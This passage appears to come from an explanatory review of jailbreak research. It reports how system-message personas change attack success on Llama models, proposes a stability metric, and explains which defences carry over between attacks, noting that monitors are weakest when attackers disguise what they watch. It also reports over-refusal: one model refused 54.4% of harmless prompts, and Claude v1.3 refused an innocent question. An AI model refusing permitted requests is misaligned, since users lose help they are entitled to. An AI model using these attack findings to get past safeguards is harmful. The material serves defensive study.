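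With the template attack, success on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rose from 2% to 58% when the model was told to be conscientious. AutoDAN's success on Llama 3.1 fell from 54% to 2% with one of the personalities. In 18 of the 21 pairings of a model and an attack, at least one personality made the attack more successful. That count overstates the effect, since the highest of five results will often beat a single result by luck. But even with only 50 requests, luck can't explain the rise on Llama 2 from one success to 29.

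No personality was consistently safe or unsafe. Conscientiousness raised the template attack's success rate on Llama 2 by 56 percentage points and PAIR's by four, but did not change AutoDAN's. Ordinary roles had similar effects. The template attack normally succeeded 14% of the time on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Asking the model to be a philosophy tutor raised that rate by 50 points, while asking it to be a performance engineer lowered it by ten.

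The researchers suggest measuring stability separately from the success rate, with

stability = 1 − 2 × (standard deviation of the success rates across system messages).

Without a system message, the template attack had similar success rates on Llama 3 (88%) and Llama 3.1 (90%). But Llama 3.1 had a lower stability score, 0.62 compared with 0.88, because the attack's success rate on it ranged from 38% to 90%.

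In the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, the system messages that made the attack more successful also shifted the activations along a direction related to refusal. The correlation was 0.94 across six conditions, and 0.61 when the researchers applied the same direction to the ordinary roles. They didn't change the activations to test for a cause. The models were small and fairly old, so newer ones may be more stable. But most cross-tests use a single system message, and a defence that transfers well under that message may not transfer in an application that gives the model a different role.

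### When protection carries over

Years of safety work have almost eliminated one kind of automated attack but barely affected another, although both use strategies that people devised. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPTFuzzer, which alters human-written templates, succeeded on 92.5% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 1.0% of requests to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in 2025. ReNeLLM, which hides a request inside an ordinary-looking task, succeeded on 83.0% and 79.5% respectively.

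A defence seems to work against different attacks when it acts on something they share. Successful jailbreaks have to produce a forbidden answer, and many produce a signal of harm in the model's activations, so defences that monitor the answer or the activations can stop unfamiliar prompts. These defences are weakest when the attacker can also disguise what they monitor. Training on varied attacks also helps, provided the examples include harmless requests disguised in the same ways.

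A model that has learned to recognise only the surface form of its training attacks can still score very well against similar ones. The best way to expose this is to give it harmless requests in the same form. Claude v1.3 provided an early example when it refused to answer an innocent question inside an immoral persona. The WildJailbreak model trained only on harmful examples blocked 99.8% of familiar attacks, the highest rate of any version the researchers trained, but it also refused 54.4% of harmless prompts in the same form.
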